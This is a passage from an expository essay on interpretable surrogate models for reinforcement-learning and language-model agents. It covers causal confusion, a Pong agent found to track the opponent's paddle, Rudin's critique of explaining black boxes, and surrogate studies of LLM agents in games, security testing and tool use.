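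The general remedy is to intervene by setting a feature to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to vary. Showing the driver a clear road with the brake light on would reveal whether the light makes the driver brake. De Haan and colleagues automate this by training one network that can act on any subset of the features. They find states where the subsets lead to different actions, ask the expert how it would act there, and keep the subset that best predicts the answers. This takes far fewer queries than DAgger.

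If the expert isn't available, they run the candidates and keep the one with the highest reward. This is a reasonable way to build a good controller, but it may not identify the features that the agent uses. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need only control over each episode's starting state, not queries or rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes a feature that influences the expert.

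### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In causal confusion, the surrogate uses the wrong feature while the agent uses the right one. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in Atari Pong, where a tree showed that an agent was using an unexpected feature.

SCoBots are agents that receive a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball. A small neural network first learns to play from these inputs, and VIPER then turns it into a decision tree. The researchers traced the tree's path for one moment of a game and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball's position.

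The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play the correlation between their heights was above 99%. The paddle is therefore a good guide to where the ball is, and may even be more reliable than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

A path through a tree can't show whether this was a quirk of the surrogate, so Delfosse and colleagues changed the game. In one version the opponent plays but is invisible, and in another it stops moving after it returns the ball. When the opponent was hidden, their own agents fell to about the level of random play. So did ordinary deep agents, which had learned from the screen image and had no connection to the tree.

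Importance maps, or saliency maps, of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of agents that play sensibly. Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents that never received the opponent's position. These played about as well as the earlier agents, whether or not the opponent was visible, so the game doesn't require a player to watch the other paddle.

The tree supplied only a hypothesis about the deep agents, and the evidence came from changing the game. Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because it produces images the network has never seen, which alone could disrupt its play. Freezing the opponent is a more convincing test because every object remains visible and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025)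 explain that this version overwrites the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value whenever the ball approaches the player. Kohler and colleagues' repair of their Pong program, which replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, also supports the hypothesis.

Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to many games. They mainly chose changes that make a game easier, such as stopping the cars in a game where a chicken crosses a road, so that a lower score couldn't be due to greater difficulty. About 130 people each tried one changed game, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. The scores of IMPALA, the deep agent least affected by the changes, fell by more than half on ten of them.

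These results show that many agents depend on details that people can do without. A result identifies the detail only when the change is narrow. An agent that fails when the cars stop may have learned to time its steps by their movement, or it may behave erratically in an unfamiliar scene.

### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin objects to using surrogates as explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched its model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its reader can't tell which. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and it may use different features even where it agrees. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should train a readable model instead.

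The experiments on causal confusion support the point about features, and the drone study shows that 97.9% agreement can guarantee little. Anyone still choosing a controller has little reason to prefer a black box with a surrogate if a readable controller performs well on the task. But people such as accident investigators and regulators don't have that choice, because someone else has already built the agent.

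Training a readable model directly can also fail. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with fitted Q iteration, which retrains a decision tree as it learns and has no finished agent to copy. On the pole-balancing task, fitted Q iteration had reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER extracted a three-node tree with a perfect score. This comparison covers only one older method on one task, and other direct methods do better.

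Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, find the best tree of a given size by searching through all of them, with no agent to copy and no knowledge of how the simulator works. If a tree has $n$ tests, each chosen from $P$ possibilities, and there are $A$ actions, the number of candidates is about

$$P^n \times A^{n+1}$$

With 40 possible tests and two actions, there are about a million trees with three tests and 42 trillion with seven. The program avoids running most of them. For example, if a run never visits a state between two thresholds, both thresholds produce the same run, so the program tries only one. The method works for deterministic environments, a limited set of actions and small trees. Demirović and colleagues acknowledge that small trees can't control every system.

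A readable model can have the same faults as a black box. The Pong tree, for example, was readable but still followed the wrong paddle. Rudin's proposal removes the mismatch between explanation and model, but someone still has to read the model and notice that a rule is odd.

Surrogates are most useful for suggesting tests of the agent. An analyst can treat a tree's rule as a hypothesis, then change the feature it uses and see whether the agent reacts. This takes little time if the rule is wrong, whereas accepting rules as facts about the agent will sometimes mislead the analyst. Such tests don't help with faults that don't show up in the surrogate, so the absence of suspicious rules is weak evidence that the agent is sound.

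### Agents built on language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models that play games or use software tools. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated rock-paper-scissors. Four language models each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 programmed opponents, which gave 90,000 choices per model. The AlphaEvolve system then used one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write and improve short programs that predict a player's next move from earlier moves and rewards. It favoured programs that predicted well on held-out games and were easy to read.

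The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learn the value of each move and keep a model of the opponent, but Gemini's opponent model is more elaborate. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues take this as an explanation of why frontier models win more often than people, though they treat the programs as hypotheses that may not correspond to the real causes of the behaviour. One could test the explanation by designing opponents against which a player with the simpler opponent model would make different moves.

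In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) built surrogates of an agent that tests computer security. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines and had a language model sort the agent's commands and the computer's responses into general categories. A learning algorithm then merged points in the runs that tended to continue in similar ways, which produced a Markov chain. In one task, the chain shows that the agent finished immediately only 30% of the time after finding what it needed, and otherwise kept exploring. The researchers still write that they don't know exactly why the agent runs one of its unnecessary checks.

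The chains contain useful knowledge about the tasks. A smaller model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts when given hints drawn from them, compared with 3 without hints. However, three other ways of writing the hints helped little or not at all. The language model that acted as the agent also produced the categories, so a chain may make the agent's behaviour look more orderly than it was.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It uses 12 public collections of logs from agents that fix software, browse websites, operate desktop computers and serve customers. The surrogate is a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted moves. Each state is the type of the agent's most recent step, such as "search" or "edit", and an arrow means that one type followed another in the log.

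The machines have only 7 to 43 states, yet they allow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. Cho and colleagues also tested them on real runs with the steps shuffled, because a machine that allowed everything would score 100% on the first test. On the eight collections in their main tests, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled versions. On five collections, knowing the last step reduced the average uncertainty about the next one from the equivalent of about five equally likely options to about two.

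The machines also help predict failure. Cho and colleagues found that a failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time for a set of telephone-support tasks and 80% of the time for one software-repair agent. Guessing would give 50%. The scores used details such as message length and error rates in each state as well as the diagram.

The diagram records only the order of the steps, so an agent that edits the right file passes through the same state as one that edits the wrong file. It also may not describe the language model. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the customer-service logs of four models and found that it could replay every model's runs perfectly. They conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the diagram more than the model does.

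The perfect replay is weak evidence for this, because the machine includes nearly every move that any of the four models made and was therefore almost certain to fit each of them. Machines built separately for each model shared 80% to 92% of their transitions, which is better evidence. If Cho and colleagues are right, a property read from such a diagram may belong to the software around the model and could change when a developer adds a tool or rewrites the instructions, even if the model stays the same.
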